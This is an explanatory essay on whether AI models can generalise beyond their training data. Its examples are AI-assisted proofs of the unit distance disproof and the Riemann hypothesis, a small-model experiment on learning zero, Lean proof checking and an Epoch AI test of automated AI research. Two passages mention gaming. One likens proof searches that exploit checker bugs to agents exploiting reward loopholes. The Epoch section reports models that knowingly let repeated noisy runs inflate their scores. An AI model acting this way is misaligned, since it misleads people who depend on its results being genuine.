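Controlled tests like EsoLang-Bench show that language models do much worse on unfamiliar problems. Some researchers go further and argue that learned models only interpolate, giving right answers only for cases much like their training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued for a version of this in 1998. He trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in 0. When he gave it a number ending in 1, it still wrote 0 as the last digit. Training changes a connection in proportion to the input it carries. The last digit had always been 0, so the connections from it never changed.

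In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet distinguished several degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation covers new cases of a familiar task, broad generalisation covers unforeseen situations across a wide range of related tasks, and extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. He thought the machine learning of the time was capable of local generalisation.

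Chollet and Marcus have both since changed their emphasis. In December 2024, after OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did well on Chollet's set of visual puzzles, he wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, probably by searching through possible chains of reasoning. Marcus responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He called it amazing and did not argue that it was interpolation, but he objected that it needed an exceptional mathematician and tools that exist only for mathematics.

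As a literal claim about convex hulls, the interpolation claim is false for almost every image classifier. The looser claim is hard to test until one says what counts as beyond the data. There are at least three possibilities:

- A new item is a case that was not in the data but that a known method can solve, such as the product of two particular ten-digit numbers.
- A new combination joins known methods in a way that nobody had tried.
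- A new concept is an idea missing from the data, as zero would be for someone who knew only the positive numbers.

Models had produced new mathematical results by 2025. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs and repeatedly modifies the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems by late May 2025. It slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on 8. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof set ten research questions that mathematicians had chosen because the answers were unlikely to be in any training data. AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

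### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives nearly 2n pairs. Erdős found a better grid with about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and he conjectured that this is also true for the best possible arrangements.

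OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the result shows that for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. Lijie Chen used the model, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof, and other mathematicians later simplified it.

The model cannot have copied this answer, which also went against prevailing opinion. The mathematician Noga Alon writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that the common belief was that Erdős was right. However, the disproof is a new combination of existing tools. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools were not new, although their use on this kind of problem appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads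 OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

A second system later found much the same combination. In *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), researchers ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem without internet access for 15 rounds, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. The 22-page draft it produced had the same central structure as OpenAI's solution, which suggests that more than one model could find the ingredients. The result is weaker evidence about discovery, because the researchers chose a problem they knew an AI had solved.

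### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. It implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's model Claude.

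The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem about equations in finite number systems. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, if a zero of multiplicity m (as x^m has at 0) counts m times. So if we construct a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a zero of multiplicity 10 at every solution of an equation, the equation has at most 100 solutions. But multiplicity depends on derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a derivative.

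Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into one with another. The chain has about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X, so about 1,000 links when X is a million. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from about this point.

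Marcus believes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) offers some support for this. In August, an employee asked Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, and it failed, though it improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line. But Alpöge's timeline for the successful proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, so the later attempt had new mathematics to build on as well as his guidance. Comparing the two attempts does not show how much the new mathematics and his guidance each contributed.

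The proof is at least a new combination, but it is unclear whether it also contains a new concept. Terence Tao had said in March that the problem would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge's description fits the second. Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in the proof, but it is too early to tell. Andreas Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Mathematician Michael Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide, which still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove.

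The length of the proof is not good evidence of brute force. Marcus cites a figure of 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that figure a joke and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. The computer-readable version had 17 million lines. A version released five days later had 76,000, less than half a percent as many, and Rubinstein (2026) also checked that version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

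A method can also be new to people without being new in concept. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof by a method that no human had thought of, but that method may still consist entirely of familiar parts. A colleague of Häggström's set a higher standard, objecting that no AI has independently posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström (2026) dismisses this as moving the goalposts in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*. Posing great questions is a real ability that these proofs do not demonstrate, but very few mathematicians have posed such a question either, and nobody concludes that the rest only interpolate.

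### Can a model discover zero?

Nobody knows exactly what data the largest models have seen, so a controlled test of new concepts needs a small model. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained language models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10, never on the left-hand side or as the whole answer. They tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

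None of the models learned to solve these, including those first trained on ordinary English text. The training data contained indirect evidence. For example, 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4 shows that 1 + 1 − 2 leaves the 4 unchanged. But a model also had to connect that fact with a symbol that appeared in its training data only at the end of longer numbers.

Adding a few sums that contained zero to the training data greatly improved accuracy. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, a model that had trained on English text got more than 60% of the test sums right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. Models that had not trained on English text needed about twice as many of these examples to reach the same accuracy. Leaving out a digit in the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, did much less harm than leaving out zero or nine. The researchers suggest that the models could interpolate from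 neighbouring digits but could not extrapolate.

This supports the interpolation claim for these models. All but two had at most 124 million parameters, those two had a billion, and all of them had to answer without writing out any steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026. People also found zero difficult. According to Zeng and colleagues, more than 2,400 years passed between the symbol's origins in Babylonia and a formal definition of zero as a number.

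### What a proof checker adds

Alpöge's proof, like Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is written in Lean, so a computer can check it. Rubinstein reports that a second, independently written checker examined the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and so on) that the main results depend on, and found no errors. A proof this long would be hard to trust without a checker, because even if each declaration had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only 23%.

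Checking also turns a low success rate per attempt into a high overall one. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 10,000. In 50,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99%, and the checker identifies it. A human reviewer who accepted every correct proof and 1% of the incorrect ones would, on average, accept about 500 incorrect proofs along with five correct ones.

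| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct proof | Correct proofs expected | Wrong proofs the reviewer is expected to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | 100 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 5 | 500 |

Only about 1% of the accepted proofs are correct, and further attempts do not change that share. With a perfect checker it is 100%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the model can never solve the problem, and that otherwise each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding. The average success rate is the same, but 50,000 attempts produce a correct proof only about half the time. Published successes also don't reveal the success rate. In Quanta Magazine's article, Tao described the results so far as scattered successes among many unreported failures.

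A long search may also find a flaw in the checker, much as agents find loopholes in their rewards. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that bugs in Lean have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities therefore used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. They also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it, which requires human judgment. According to Aaronson, by November 20 mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked Lean certificates but none that had them.

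Checking a proof does not explain it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that these AI proofs do not. Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics and does not affect whether a model can reach correct conclusions beyond its training data.

### Research without a perfect checker

Few other fields have anything like Lean. A proposed drug may need a trial with thousands of patients, and the result may not hold for other patients. Even in machine learning, where a computer can score every idea, the scores depend partly on luck.

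*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. In the published method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen this method, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

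Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation made useless changes look better. Both correctly predicted in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs of a worthless method will be about 1.9 points above average. In Lean, by contrast, all 20 attempts to prove a false statement would fail.

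The test is evidence that the successes in mathematics do not extend to all research, but it is not strong evidence for the interpolation claim. Two newer models had probably seen the human method in training and still did not match its results, so carrying out an idea was difficult even when it was in the data. The test also covers only one invention, and another might have been easier or harder.

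### Why the impossibility theorems still hold

The impossibility theorems for shifted data concern questions that the available information doesn't settle. In the example with odd and even numbers, either answer for the even numbers was consistent with everything the learner knew. The Riemann hypothesis is different because it follows from axioms that mathematicians had already written down, and only the computation from the axioms to the conclusion was missing. A checker also gives feedback on every new attempt, which the learners in those theorems never receive. No checker can establish before 2030 whether emeralds are green or grue, because neither answer follows from what anyone knows.

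The no-free-lunch theorems also have a counterpart for search. Suppose exactly one of N candidate proofs is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct. Finding it takes (N + 1)/2 checks on average, whatever order they are tried in. A model can do better only if some kinds of candidate are more likely to be correct than others and training has biased the model towards those kinds. Its success on open problems is evidence that mathematics has such regularities and that some of them carry over from solved problems to unsolved ones.

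A checker also doesn't make every search feasible. When labels are encrypted with a 128-bit key, anyone can quickly test a proposed key against the labels, but there are 2^128 keys to try. If P equals NP, there is a method that finds any Lean proof in time polynomial in the proof's length. That question remains open, but AI has settled a simpler algebraic version of it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released Lean-checked proofs in November 2026 that two classes of problems called VP and VNP are different. The proofs show that no algebraic method can compute the permanent of a table of numbers in polynomial time as the table grows. For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant, which is ad − bc for the same table, is easy to compute for tables of any practical size.
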